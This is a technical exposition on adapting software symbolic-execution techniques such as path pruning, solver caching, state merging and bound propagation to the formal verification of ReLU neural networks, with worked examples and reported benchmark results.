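The architecture of a feed-forward network fixes the number of iterations, so unrolling its loops covers every run, whereas unrolling a loop 20 times in ordinary software covers only the runs that need at most 20 iterations. The network's execution tree is therefore finite, symbolic execution always terminates, and every completed path computes one affine function.

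Unrolled code can be slow to analyze. Gopinath and colleagues studied an MNIST network with 784 inputs followed by four layers of ten neurons. Its unrolled code contains 8,140 multiplications but at most 40 if-statements. They report that a straightforward method can take considerable time to build the path condition for even one path. Solving that condition can be difficult for a modern solver even when only one pixel is symbolic, because the solver must parse and simplify expressions that are very long, though mathematically simple. Keeping the current affine function as a matrix of numbers avoids much of this work.

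Schlüter and Nolte call piecewise linear networks, which include ReLU networks, an "extremely benign use case" for symbolic execution because, as programs, they have no loops or side effects and contain only linear conditions and assignments. An engine can therefore analyze every path exactly, without the approximations that real software often requires. Schlüter and Nolte store the result as a decision tree with linear inequalities at the branches and affine functions at the leaves.

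The same paper concedes that the size of this tree will probably always be a problem, since most networks of interest have at least 100 neurons, and 100 neurons can produce up to 2^100 leaves. It concludes that exhaustive symbolic execution is almost always infeasible, and that most practical tools explore only some of the paths or stop partway along them.

"Benign" accurately describes the work on each path, but not the number of paths. The concession seems right for image networks but is a little too pessimistic for networks with very few inputs, where Hanin and Rolnick's results suggest that the number of regions typically grows polynomially in N.

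### Paths of equal length

Some techniques depend on certain paths being shorter than others. Another of Godefroid's examples is a function that looks for a character c in a string s:

```
i = 0
while s[i] ≠ c:
    if s[i] = 0: return -1
    i = i + 1
return i
```

For a string of at most n characters, the function can make about 2n tests but has at most 2n paths, because one outcome of each test ends the search. Parsers and input checks often have this form, so their number of paths grows only linearly with the number of tests. In a translated network, neither outcome of a test ends the run. An inactive neuron outputs zero, and the program moves on to the next neuron.

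This removes the basis for several common heuristics:

- **Preferring short paths.** KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution engine, can choose paths at random with probabilities that depend partly on their length, as Baldoni and colleagues describe. This stops paths that circle in a loop from crowding out the others. In a network all complete paths have N decisions, so length gives no reason to prefer one over another.
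- **Heading for the nearest target.** Other engines give priority to paths that are few steps away from a chosen line of code. The line that checks a network's output is equally far away on every path, and every path reaches it.
- **Cutting off deep paths.** A depth limit in ordinary software still lets the engine finish the shorter paths. In a network with 300 neurons, a limit of 299 decisions finishes none of them, and a limit of 300 excludes nothing.

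Paths have equal length here in the sense that they contain the same number of if-statements, but the number of forks can still vary because earlier phases sometimes imply later ones. In the running example, every path has seven if-statements, but if the engine processes the neurons in program order, the 13 feasible paths fork only three, four or five times. For example, if u, v and p are all inactive, the other four phases are already determined. An engine can detect this only by calling the solver as it explores, so it cannot sort the paths by number of forks in advance.

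A verifier can also end a path early if it proves that no continuation can violate the property. This exit depends on the verifier's own calculations about the output, because the program's code has no early return.

### ReLU without a branch

Whether a ReLU appears as an if-statement depends partly on how the network is represented. Gopinath and colleagues list the lack of branching in typical networks as one of the obstacles to applying symbolic execution, and their translation introduces the branches. A compiler may remove them again by computing max(0, x) with a conditional instruction, which modern processors provide to select one of two values without jumping to different code.

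A symbolic execution engine then has no reason to fork. Instead it stores an expression of the form ite(condition, A, B), short for "if-then-else", which equals A if the condition holds and B otherwise. In the running example the first neuron becomes

h1 = ite(a + 2b > 0, a + 2b, 0).

The pre-activation p is the sum of four such expressions minus 2, and the output has more ite expressions built on these. The engine follows one path and sends the solver one formula with seven two-way choices. The plane still has 13 activation regions, but the solver now has to handle them rather than the engine.

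Baldoni and colleagues mention a case where replacing branches in this way exponentially reduced the number of paths when a symbolic engine compared two implementations of the same program. The total time may or may not fall too. A good solver can sometimes rule out many combinations at once, which it couldn't do if the paths were separate. But the engine no longer has a compact matrix for each path, and the solver has to work with a large nested formula.

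Path counts from different tools are therefore hard to compare. When symbolic execution covers a whole network in one path, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how the compiler translated ReLU and how long the solver took. The number of unstable neurons is a safer measure of difficulty, since it is the same whether or not ReLU compiles to a branch.

### Where loops return

A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same weights at every step. It stores some values in memory units and reads them at the next step. These repeated steps form a loop, so techniques for loops can be applied again.

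A recurrent network can still be unrolled if the number of steps is limited. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) describes making one copy of the network for each step and replacing the memory units in each later copy with values from the copy before it. For n memory units and t steps, this adds (t − 1) · n nodes. The paper describes unrolling as the only general approach at the time, practical only for small networks and few steps. The recurrent networks in Manino and colleagues' benchmark are also small, with at most 64 units and four steps, but they use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

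An invariant can avoid the unrolling. Consider a single memory unit that starts at m_0 = 0 and follows

m_t = ReLU(m_(t−1) + x_t),

where every input x_t lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the property to verify is that m_100 never exceeds 100. The unrolled network has 100 ReLU neurons, and all 2^100 activation patterns are feasible, because small positive inputs keep the memory low enough for the next input to reset it to zero. The invariant m_t ≤ t settles the question with one short argument. It holds at t = 0, and each step adds at most 1. For larger networks the difficult part is finding an invariant that is both true and strong enough to prove the property.

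The pattern estimates for typical feed-forward networks are also less reliable for unrolled recurrent networks. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem assumes that no two connections share a weight, but an unrolled recurrent network reuses all its weights at every step. The triangle-wave network, for example, applies the same two-neuron function L times and has 2^L regions.

A feed-forward network can also become part of a loop in the surrounding system. One call to an ACAS Xu network contains no input-dependent loop, but to show that two aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter, a verifier must consider repeated calls, with the aircraft moving between them. Ten calls to a network with 300 neurons involve 3,000 ReLU decisions, and the aircraft's motion may add nonlinear formulas. An invariant, such as a set of safe positions that the aircraft never leave, could remove the need to analyze the whole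 sequence of calls.

Language models also generate text in a loop. They produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, append it to the input and run again until they produce an end marker or reach a length limit. The number of iterations depends on the input, so paths have different lengths. Loop bounding therefore has the same weakness as in ordinary software, because a proof that covers the first 50 tokens does not cover later ones.

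## Techniques that assume branches are independent or irrelevant

Many branches in ordinary programs have little to do with each other. A file parser may, for example, test one byte for a version number and independently test another for a compression flag. Some techniques against path explosion exploit this by solving unrelated conditions separately. Others ignore a difference between two paths if later code makes little or no use of it. Both kinds need sparse dependence, meaning that each branch affects only a few later ones. Dense layers, in which every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input, have very little of it.

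### How one phase changes later conditions

On each activation region, every pre-activation is an affine function of the input, just like the network's output. With the phases of all earlier layers fixed, and A_i again the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros for the phases of layer i, the pre-activations of layer k are

z_k = W_k A_(k−1) W_(k−1) … A_1 W_1 x + constant.

Stargalla and colleagues build this formula one layer at a time and show that the resulting inequalities describe exactly the inputs with the chosen pattern. The first layer's pre-activations don't depend on any phase, so its inequalities are correct. The first layer's outputs are therefore correct, which makes the second layer's inequalities correct, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

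Each row of the matrix product holds the coefficients of one neuron's branch condition. The weights are the same on every path, so only the A matrices can change the condition.

Suppose that neuron j in an earlier layer switches from inactive to active while all other phases stay the same. One diagonal entry changes from 0 to 1, and the pre-activation of a later neuron m changes by

c · z_j(x),

where z_j(x) is the pre-activation of j as a function of the input. To find c, multiply the weights along each route from j to m that passes only through active neurons, then add up the products. For neighboring layers, c is a single weight. Neuron m keeps its old condition only if c = 0, which almost never happens between dense layers unless a whole layer in between is inactive.

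In the running example, p has a weight of 1 on each of the four first-layer neurons, so the product adds the rows of the active ones. At the input (3, 2) these are u and −v, and (1, 2) + (−1, 2) = (0, 4) gives the familiar 4b − 2. The four first-layer cases give four different conditions:

| First-layer case | Active neurons | Pre-activation of p | p is active if |
|---|---|---|---|
| u > 0, v > 0 | u, v | 2a − 2 | a > 1 |
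| u > 0, v < 0 | u, −v | 4b − 2 | b > 1/2 |
| u < 0, v > 0 | −u, v | −4b − 2 | b < −1/2 |
| u < 0, v < 0 | −u, −v | −2a − 2 | a < −1 |

Going from the second row to the first switches v on and −v off. This adds v − (−v) = 2v = 2a − 4b, which is the difference between 2a − 2 and 4b − 2. But the neuron q takes only the output of u as input, so its pre-activation is a + 2b − 6 if u is active and −6 otherwise, whatever the phase of v.

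Nonzero weights can also cancel. In the six-neuron network from Stargalla and colleagues, the first layer computes x, y and −y, and one second-layer neuron computes −ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). The last two terms always add to y, so when y changes sign, two first-layer phases flip but the second-layer neuron's condition stays the same. This cancellation requires exactly matching weights, which are unlikely in a trained network.

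The number of possible conditions grows quickly with depth. With two inputs and 32 neurons per layer, the first layer has up to 529 regions, so a second-layer neuron can have up to 529 conditions. Applying the same bound to the second layer gives up to about 280,000 conditions for a third-layer neuron.

### Fewer patterns, but no separate parts

Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, give a program at the opposite extreme, which they say is common in device drivers, file parsers and embedded systems:

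```
if input[0] = 'A': ...
if input[1] = 'B': ...
if input[2] = 'C': ...
```

With seven such tests on seven unrelated bytes, all 2^7 = 128 paths are feasible. An engine that checks both sides of every if-statement on every path sends 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 254 queries to the solver. But 14 queries are enough to check whether each of the seven constraints can be true and whether it can be false. Because the bytes are unrelated, any combination of these feasible outcomes is also feasible.

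Dependence between branches has two effects. It can make combinations of phases impossible, which lowers the number of patterns, and it prevents a solver from treating the branches separately. How strong the first effect is depends on the number of inputs:

| Program | Inputs | Feasible patterns | What the solver must handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tests on separate bytes | 7 | 128 | seven constraints with one variable each |
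| One dense layer of seven neurons, random weights | 7 | 128 | systems of seven inequalities in seven variables |
| Running example | 2 | 13 | systems of up to seven inequalities in two variables |

These counts apply to the whole input space. The running example benefits from the first effect because it has more neurons than inputs. The dense layer in the middle row and a single layer of 96 neurons that reads a whole MNIST image do not. The constraints in such layers can't be solved separately either.

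### Splitting constraints into independent groups

Baldoni and colleagues attribute the constraint independence optimization to EXE, a symbolic execution engine that preceded KLEE. The engine groups constraints that share a variable, directly or through a chain of other constraints. To check whether a new condition can hold, it sends the solver only that condition's group. In the byte program, a query about `input[6]` leaves out the constraints on the other six bytes.

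In a dense layer, the first neuron's condition depends on every input, so it puts all the inputs in one group. Every later query then contains the entire path condition. In the running example, the first if-statement's condition, a + 2b > 0, links a and b.

Changing variables sometimes helps. If u and v replace a and b as the coordinates, two of the first-layer conditions involve only u and the other two only v. But bounds on the inputs can link u and v again. If a and b must lie between 0 and 4, then 0 ≤ u + v ≤ 8 and 0 ≤ u − v ≤ 16. The pre-activation of p, |u| + |v| − 2, links them even without bounds.

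Another way of writing the constraints can make them look more separate than they are. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses two variables for each neuron, s for its pre-activation and z for its output. An active neuron has s ≥ 0 and z = s, while an inactive one has s ≤ 0 and z = 0. Each of these constraints involves only one neuron. However, the equations for the weighted sums connect each s to the whole previous layer. An engine must include these equations when it groups the constraints, so it again gets a single group.

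Baldoni and colleagues describe a related technique that divides the inputs rather than the constraints. It puts inputs in separate blocks if they never jointly affect a statement, either directly or through a chain of dependences. It then explores one block at a time symbolically while holding the others at concrete values. For the byte program, this replaces 128 combinations with seven explorations of two paths each.

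A dense network has only one block, so the method saves nothing. Splitting the inputs into separate blocks anyway would be worse, because the engine could then miss violations. Suppose again that a and b lie between 0 and 4 and positive outputs are forbidden. Starting from (2, 2), varying a alone gives outputs up to 0, and varying b alone gives outputs up to −2. Neither search finds a violation, but the input (4, 3) produces an output of 2.

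### Caching solver answers

A cache of earlier solver answers works well together with constraint independence, because small groups of constraints recur more often than complete path conditions. Baldoni and colleagues describe the cache in KLEE, which can answer a query in three ways without calling the solver:

- If the cache contains a subset of the query's constraints that has no solution, the query has none either.
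- If it contains a solution for a superset, that solution also satisfies the query.
- If it contains a solution for a subset, the engine tests whether that solution happens to satisfy the remaining constraints.

For the byte program, splitting and caching together reduce the 254 queries to 14. When the engine reaches the test on `input[6]` again on another path, the relevant constraint is the same, so the answer is already in the cache.

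Dense layers break this pattern because the same line of code produces different constraints on different paths. An answer about p that involves 4b − 2 > 0 does not help in the first-layer case where the condition is 2a − 2 > 0. First-layer conditions, however, are the same on every path, so once the solver has shown that u and −u cannot both be active, the engine can reuse that result everywhere. This is close to the conflict clauses that modern solvers learn.

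*Enhancing Reuse of Constraint Solutions to Improve Symbolic Execution* (2015) presents GreenTrie, a cache that also uses logical implication to reuse answers. For example, if x > 3 contradicts the other constraints in a query, then x > 5 does too, even though the formulas differ. In the paper's experiments, GreenTrie reused more answers than the earlier framework Green and saved significant time.

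In dense layers, one constraint rarely implies another. Apart from trivial cases, one linear inequality implies another only if their boundaries are parallel, and changing the phase of an early neuron usually tilts the boundaries of later ones. For example, p switches at a = 1 in one case and at b = 1/2 in a neighboring case, and these lines are perpendicular. Another difference is that GreenTrie handles linear constraints over integers, whereas a verifier usually treats a network's inputs as real numbers.

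Implication is more useful for input bounds. If a solver has proved that no input with a and b between 0 and 4 produces a certain pattern, the same holds for the smaller square within 0.5 of (3, 2). A verifier that checks the same image with decreasing values of ε can therefore reuse its infeasibility proofs. Retraining the network would normally make the proofs useless, because it changes the weights and therefore the constraints.

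KLEE's third rule also carries over, however dense the layers are. Any input that satisfies the path condition before an if-statement must take one of the two branches. If the engine keeps such an input, running the network on it shows that one branch is feasible, so only the other needs the solver. In the running example, an engine that explores the neurons in program order and ignores boundary inputs reaches an if-statement 33 times across all partial paths. Checking both branches each time would take 66 solver queries. The rule avoids at least 33 of them, but the number of queries still grows exponentially.

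### Discarding paths that differ only in unread values

Two paths can reach the same line of code with different values in memory and then behave identically. *RWset* uses this to drop any path whose remaining side effects must match those of a path already explored. On a mix of open-source applications and device drivers, it reduced the number of paths by several orders of magnitude.

Bugrara and Engler (2013), in *Redundant State Detection for Dynamic Symbolic Execution*, develop a similar method for tools that try to reach every line of code. Their example is:

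```
if w: print "X"
else: print "Y"
if m: exit 0
else: exit 1
```

Suppose the engine first explores a path with w = 0 and m = 1, which prints Y and exits with 0. A second path, with w = 1 and m = 1, prints X and then reaches the test of m. The engine can discard the second path there, because no remaining line depends on w and m has the same value as before. It drops a third path with w = 2 and m = 1 immediately, but it must continue with a path where m = 0, because only that path reaches `exit 1`.

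The engine works backwards from the lines it has not yet covered and collects the values that could affect whether execution reaches them. It then compares paths only on the constraints involving those values. Bugrara and Engler tested this on 66 programs and report an average speedup of 50.5 times, with a median of 10. For 12 programs, the engine explored everything that remained.

For a ReLU network, the result depends on the engine's goal. If the goal is to cover every line, the method discards far too much. In the running example, the input (0, 4) makes u, −v, p, q and r active and the other two neurons inactive. The input (0, −1/4) reverses all seven phases. These two tests cover both branches of every if-statement, so the engine would treat everything else as redundant and stop. Neither test produces a positive output, so the engine would miss the violation at (4, 3).

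A verifier can prevent this by adding an error line that the program reaches only if the output is forbidden. That line stays uncovered until the engine finds a violation, and reaching it depends on the outputs of all the neurons that feed into the final result. In a dense network, the engine must then compare every value the next layer will read. Two paths with different early phases normally have different formulas for those values, so neither can replace the other.

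The program never reads h1 to h4 again after computing p, q and r, but by then the differences in their values have already passed into p, q and r. Baldoni and colleagues also mention methods that group paths by the part of the code that affects the output. These methods face the same difficulty on a dense network, because nearly every neuron can affect the output on every path.

### Merging paths

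State merging combines two paths that meet at the same line. The engine joins their path conditions with "or" and stores each value that differs between them as an if-then-else (ite) expression. Merging loses no information, but it gives the solver a more complicated formula.

*Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution* (Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues, 2012) uses a simplified version of the Unix program `echo` to explain when merging is worthwhile. The program prints its arguments and then a new line, which it omits if the first argument is "-n". After the check for "-n", there are two states that differ in two variables. If "-n" was given, `arg`, the position of the next argument to print, is 2, and `r`, which controls the final new line, is 0. Otherwise, both are 1.

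Merging at this point is a bad idea because the loops that follow use `arg` in every iteration. On separate paths, `arg` is a known number, so the engine can evaluate many of the loop conditions directly. After merging, it needs the solver for them. The variable `r` matters much less because the program tests it only once, at the end. Merging later, when both states have `arg` = 2 and differ only in `r`, can save time.

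Merging is even more effective inside the loop that prints the characters of an argument. If each of N arguments has up to L characters, the possible lengths produce L^N states. States that finish the same argument after different numbers of characters differ only in a counter that the program never uses again. Merging them does not make later queries harder, and it brings the number of states back to two.

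To choose between such cases automatically, Kuznetsov and colleagues estimate how many later branch conditions depend on each variable, giving less weight to branches that a path is less likely to reach. The engine does not merge two states if they have different concrete values for a variable whose estimate exceeds a fixed share of the total. In their example, the total is 2.92 and the share is one half, so the limit is 1.46. The estimate for `arg` is 1.6, so the engine does not merge the states, while the estimate for `r` is below the limit at 1.32. Combined with a method for finding merge opportunities during the search, this approach gave speedups of several orders of magnitude over earlier published results on the 96 GNU Coreutils, which are standard command-line tools.

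This rule would not prevent merging in a network, even though later conditions depend heavily on the merged values. It applies only to variables that are concrete in both states, whereas a ReLU's output is the concrete number 0 on the inactive side and a symbolic sum on the active side.

The same paper gives a fuller cost model, which the prototype does not implement. It recommends merging if

(ζ − 1) · Q_ite + Q_add < Q_t,

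where Q_t is the number of later queries on one unmerged path, Q_ite is the number of those that would contain a new ite expression, and Q_add is the number of extra queries that merging would cause. A query with a new ite expression costs ζ times as much as one without.

At a ReLU, Q_add is zero. For the last neuron in a dense layer, every later test depends on the merged value, so Q_ite equals Q_t and the condition reduces to ζ < 2. Merging is then worthwhile only if queries take less than twice as long to solve. That may be true for one merged neuron, but ζ is a constant in the model, and with 96 merged neurons the solver may have to consider up to 2^96 combinations.

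Merging at every ReLU has the same effect as compiling ReLU without a branch. It produces one path and one large formula, and leaves all the case splitting to the solver. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite earlier work by Hansen and others in which merging all states at the same program location increased total solving time in two of three examples.

The size of the formula can also become a problem. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (Trabish, Shoham and colleagues, 2023) describes a function that scans a buffer of up to m characters. Merging its paths gives a formula whose size is proportional to m. If the program passes the merged result to a second call, merging again gives a formula whose size is at least proportional to m².

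Stacked ReLU layers make this worse because each layer uses the merged values of the previous one, and ite(s > 0, s, 0) contains s twice. For three layers of 32 neurons, the fully expanded output would contain 133,152 ite expressions. A verifier should always give each neuron's output its own variable, which keeps the number at 96 but does not remove any of the choices.

Trabish and colleagues shorten merged formulas by looking for repetition. If several paths contain the conditions s[0] = 97, s[1] = 97 and so on, a single statement about all positions up to k can replace them. The conditions must be identical except for a number such as the position. Neurons in a dense layer have unrelated weights, so the method would fall back on ordinary merging.

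Under the cost model, merging the outputs of the last hidden layer adds relatively little work, because they affect only the final check of the network's output. In the running example, a verifier could therefore keep the four first-layer cases separate and merge p, q and r within each case. This would produce four formulas with at most three choices each, rather than 13 separate paths or one formula with seven choices. The speed of this compromise would have to be tested on larger networks, since the number of first-layer cases also grows quickly.

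### Networks with sparser dependence

Pruning removes connections from a network by setting some of its weights to zero. Caching starts to benefit at lower levels of pruning than splitting does. If a second-layer neuron takes input from only five first-layer neurons, it has at most 2^5 = 32 different conditions, however wide the network is. The same constraints then recur on many paths, so the cache is more likely to contain them.

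Splitting a layer into independent groups requires much more extreme pruning. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons where a random 5% of the weights remain, each neuron is still connected to about five inputs, and the overlaps link about 99% of the inputs and neurons into one group. The layer breaks up into many small groups only when the average neuron has fewer than about one connection. Structured pruning can be more effective. If it leaves two subnetworks that share no inputs or neurons, a solver can treat their activation patterns separately, although the final output may still combine the subnetworks' results.

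Depth also weakens the effect of pruning. If each neuron has five incoming connections, a neuron in the second layer can depend on up to 25 inputs, and one in the third layer on up to 125.

Convolutional layers are sparse by design. With a 3 × 3 filter, each first-layer neuron depends on 9 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image and shares pixels with at most 24 of the other 675 neurons of the same filter. If the layers above use the same filter size and move one pixel at a time, the patch of input that can affect a neuron (its receptive field) grows to 5 × 5 in the second layer and 7 × 7 in the third. Dependence stays local for several layers, usually until a dense layer near the output.

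Locality alone does not produce independent groups, because neighboring patches overlap. In the earlier example with five inputs, the four neurons test x_1 − x_2, x_2 − x_3, x_3 − x_4 and x_4 − x_5. The first and last tests share no input, but the two in between link them. If the query fixes x_3, the neurons split into two independent groups of two. Constraint independence is therefore most promising for convolutional networks when only a few separate patches of the image may vary.

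If every ReLU in a layer is off, as in the second layer of the running example around the origin, the next layer receives only zeros. All later phases and the output are then constant, provided that no connection skips the layer. A verifier can check that output once and discard every other path that reaches the same state.

All the neurons in a wide layer are rarely inactive at once. If each of 32 neurons were inactive with probability one half, independently of the others, the whole layer would be inactive for about one input in four billion. It is more common for a few neurons to remain active. If k neurons are active, the later layers depend on the input only through those neurons' k outputs, so they behave like a network with at most k inputs. This may be one reason the very narrow networks that Gaines and Bi measured had so few regions.

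### Measuring density before choosing a technique

The share of nonzero weights is easy to compute, but it can be misleading because verification concerns a particular set of inputs. A more useful measurement takes four steps:

1. Compute lower and upper bounds on every pre-activation over the allowed inputs, and set aside the neurons that these bounds prove stable. A neuron that is always inactive passes nothing on, and one that is always active never causes a split.
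2. Link each unstable neuron to the variable inputs that can affect it, and count the separate groups. The work is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero weights.
3. Run the network on a sample of allowed inputs. For each one, compute how strongly the output of each earlier unstable neuron affects each later unstable neuron and the final output. This number is c from the start of the section, and the automatic differentiation in standard machine learning software can compute it.
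4. Count how many different conditions each later neuron has across the sample.

Sampling can miss small regions, so the count in the last step is a lower bound. A verifier that treats very small values of c as zero would have to include the largest error this could cause in its bounds, because a small change may still push a later neuron across its boundary.

The measurements relate to the techniques as follows:

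| Measurement | Technique it supports |
|---|---|
| Several separate groups of inputs | Constraint independence |
| Few different conditions per neuron | Caching solver answers |
| Earlier values with c = 0 for all later neurons and the output | Discarding redundant paths |
| Merged values that affect few later conditions | State merging |

The running example shows why the query matters. Between its two hidden layers, 6 of the 12 possible connections have nonzero weights. If the query keeps a within 0.5 of 3 and b within 0.5 of 2, only v, −v and q are unstable. Neither v nor −v affects q, and q has the single condition a + 2b > 6 throughout this square, so the solver's answers about q are easier to reuse. But all three neurons depend on both a and b, so the constraints still form one group.

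The third step should also include the output. In this square p is always active, but its formula switches between 4b − 2 and 2a − 2 when v changes phase, and the output changes with it. Someone who measured only unstable neurons would wrongly conclude that the phase of v has no further effect.

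## Pruning impossible patterns and learning from conflicts

Dependence between neurons makes constraint splitting and caching ineffective, but it also makes many combinations of phases impossible. A verifier can detect these impossible combinations early and remember them. Both ideas come from software analysis and apply to ReLU networks with some changes.

### Checking path prefixes

A symbolic execution engine normally calls the solver at every fork and drops any path prefix whose inequalities have no solution. In a network, all paths pass through the same layers, so the engine can instead check less often, for example once per layer.

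For the running example over the whole plane, ignoring boundary inputs, the number of solver queries is:

| When the engine checks | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Only after the last neuron | 2^7 | 128 |
| After each layer | 16 + 4 × 8 | 48 |
| After each neuron | 2 × 33 | 66 |

In the middle row, the engine tests all 16 combinations of first-layer phases, finds that four are feasible, and extends each of those with the eight combinations of second-layer phases.

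Checking once per layer needs the fewest queries here only because the layers are tiny. For a layer of w neurons, it takes 2^w queries for every feasible prefix. A single layer of 32 neurons with two inputs would take about 4.3 billion queries to find at most 529 feasible patterns, while checking after each neuron would take at most 10,976. An engine should therefore check wide layers neuron by neuron or in small groups.

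Böing and colleagues, who also gave the two-neuron example with weights w and −w, measured the effect of prefix checking in 2022. They translated two networks into programs, enumerated the feasible paths with the solver Z3, and checked a property on those paths only. The property was a simple assertion about the outputs, used to test whether networks are equivalent. They compared this method with giving the whole formula to Z3 or to MathSAT, a solver optimized for linear arithmetic.

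| Task | ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerate paths, checking complete patterns only | 19 | unfinished after 5 days |
| Enumerate paths layer by layer | 19 | 5 hours |
| The same, in parallel | 19 | 50 minutes |
| Enumerate paths layer by layer, in parallel | 38 | 15 hours |
| Check the property on the feasible paths, in parallel | 38 | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| Solve the whole formula with MathSAT | 38 | 43 minutes |
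| Solve the whole formula with Z3 | 38 | 5.9 days |

Enumeration saves time when checking many properties of the same network, because the list of feasible patterns does not depend on the property. Including the 15 hours of preparation, it becomes faster than MathSAT after about 24 properties, assuming that they all take as long as this one. It is about nine times faster than Z3 even for a single property. These are elapsed times on a server with 72 processors, so the comparison favors enumeration if the other solvers ran on only one.

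Böing and colleagues report that only about 1% of patterns were feasible in their tests. For 19 ReLUs, that is about 5,000 of 524,288. The figure is very unlikely to apply to the larger network, where 1% would be 2.7 billion patterns, far too many to check in five and a half minutes. The feasible share normally shrinks as a network grows, because the number of sign combinations grows much faster than the number of regions.

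### Pushing sets of inputs through the network

Geometric path enumeration runs the network on a whole set of inputs at once and divides the set only when it has to. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, represent each set as

{c + Gα : α satisfies P},

where c is a vector, G is a matrix and P is a list of linear inequalities. They call this a star set. It holds the same information as the symbolic state described earlier: c and G are the affine function computed so far, and P is the path condition.

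Each layer updates c and G as before, but at each ReLU the method now first uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest pre-activation in the set. It splits the set in two, adding one inequality to each half, only if this range crosses zero.

In the running example, over the square of inputs within 0.5 of (3, 2), the pre-activation of u ranges from 5.5 to 8.5, so u needs no cut. The pre-activation of v ranges from −2.5 to 0.5, so the method cuts the square along the line a = 2b. The neurons −u and −v have only one possible phase in each half, and p is active in both. The pre-activation of q is never negative in the half with v ≥ 0, but it ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 in the other half, which needs a second cut. Since r is inactive throughout, the method finishes with three sets and never creates an empty one.

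Bak and colleagues mostly tried to reduce the number of linear programs. They keep a concrete input from each set, which shows that one phase is feasible without a linear program, much as KLEE reuses old solutions. They also enclose P in a box. The range of an affine function over a box can be computed with a simple sum, and if this range doesn't include zero, no linear program is needed. After each cut, the method tries to shrink the box.

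For one ACAS Xu query, the original approach of copying the set and testing both halves hit the 10-minute limit. Computing bounds instead took 399 seconds, and keeping a concrete input reduced this to 166 seconds. With all the improvements, the query took 50 seconds, or 10 seconds on twelve threads. Every version explores the same paths, so the speedup comes entirely from doing less work per path.

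The final version solved all 180 queries for four ACAS Xu properties in under ten minutes each on a laptop. One of the harder queries had 484,555 paths, compared with 2^300 sign combinations. It took 655 seconds on a single thread and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server. At the server's rate, processing the roughly 2 × 10^10 regions estimated earlier for a complete ACAS Xu input space would take about a week.

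Enumeration must follow every path even if the property is easy to prove. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires an output to be no higher than 1,500, and on the first network that output never reaches 1. Enumeration took 10 seconds to verify the property. Neurify, a tool that computes rough bounds on the outputs and refines them only if necessary, took 0.1 seconds. Enumeration was faster on some harder queries. For a query with 338,600 paths, it took 88 seconds and Neurify took 393.

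Bak and colleagues also ran their tool on image networks with hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons. It succeeded when the allowed perturbation was small enough, but they consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths soon becomes too large. This is consistent with the counts for typical networks, where the exponent is the number of inputs.

### Implied phases

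A neuron's phase is implied when it follows from phases already fixed, so the verifier does not need to split on that neuron. When an engine explores the running example neuron by neuron over the whole plane, it reaches 33 if-statements, of which only 12 are real forks and the other 21 have an implied phase.

A linear program can detect all 21 impossible patterns, but bound propagation finds some of them with less computation. It passes lower and upper bounds from neuron to neuron. If u is inactive, its output is 0, so the pre-activation of q is −6 and q must be inactive. In the same way, r is inactive whenever −v is. These two rules eliminate 9 of the 21 patterns.

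Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, built this into a verifier called Planet. Each time Planet decides a phase, it propagates bounds forwards and backwards through the network and fixes any phase the bounds imply. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, much less than solving a linear program takes. Ehlers compares it to unit propagation in SAT solvers, which search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. If "A or B or C" must hold and the solver has made A and B false, unit propagation makes C true.

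Suppose a and b must lie between 0 and 4 and the verifier decides that r is active. This requires 2b − a > 6. Since a is at least 0, b must exceed 3, and since b is at most 4, a must be below 2. With these tighter bounds, u is above 6 and v is negative. This fixes the phases of the two opposite neurons, −u and −v, and makes p and q active. One decision has fixed the other six phases, and a single linear program can check the rest.

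Phases that remain open need a relaxation, a convex over-approximation that covers both phases of a ReLU at once. If a pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and m > 0, Planet requires the neuron's output h to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU between l and m. If the linear program has no solution even with these looser constraints, no input can violate the property with the phases fixed so far. The verifier can then discard every activation pattern that includes those phases.

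Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. The commercial optimizer Gurobi and the solver Yices were too slow to be practical on the plain formulas. With Planet's relaxation added, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases, but Yices was still slower. The relaxation therefore seems to have mattered more in these tests than Planet's specialized search.

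### Storing the reason for a dead end

Pruning one subtree saves more work if the verifier can apply the same reasoning elsewhere. Software tools do this by interpolation. After an engine shows that no continuation from a line of code reaches an error, it computes a general condition under which this remains true and attaches the condition to that line. If another path reaches the line and meets the condition, the engine stops exploring that path.

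*TracerX* (Jaffar, Maghareh and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a program that walks through a graph from node 1 to node 4, adds up the distances in a variable d, and asserts that d is at least 90 at the end. The first path goes through nodes 2 and 3, with length 20 + 40 + 60 = 120. The only step out of node 3 leads to node 4 and adds 60, so any path that reaches node 3 with d ≥ 30 satisfies the assertion. The engine stores this condition at node 3. When a second path arrives straight from node 1 with d = 35, the engine can stop exploring it.

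On this example, TracerX handles graphs of 1,000 nodes, while KLEE handles at most 25. But computing the conditions takes time, and Jaffar and colleagues expect this overhead to outweigh the benefit on some programs.

Baldoni and colleagues point out that such a condition is sound only if it accounts for all paths through its location. Loops make this difficult in ordinary programs. A feed-forward network has no loops, so a verifier can explore all continuations from a given neuron and attach a condition there. In the running example, a suitable condition just before p is h1 ≤ 6 and h4 ≤ 6, where h1 and h4 are the outputs of u and −v. When this holds, q and r are inactive and the output can't be positive. A path with u inactive and v active has h1 = h4 = 0, so the engine could stop before p.

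This condition is short because q and r each depend on only one first-layer neuron. In a dense layer, the condition would usually involve the outputs of all its neurons, and another path would be less likely to satisfy it.

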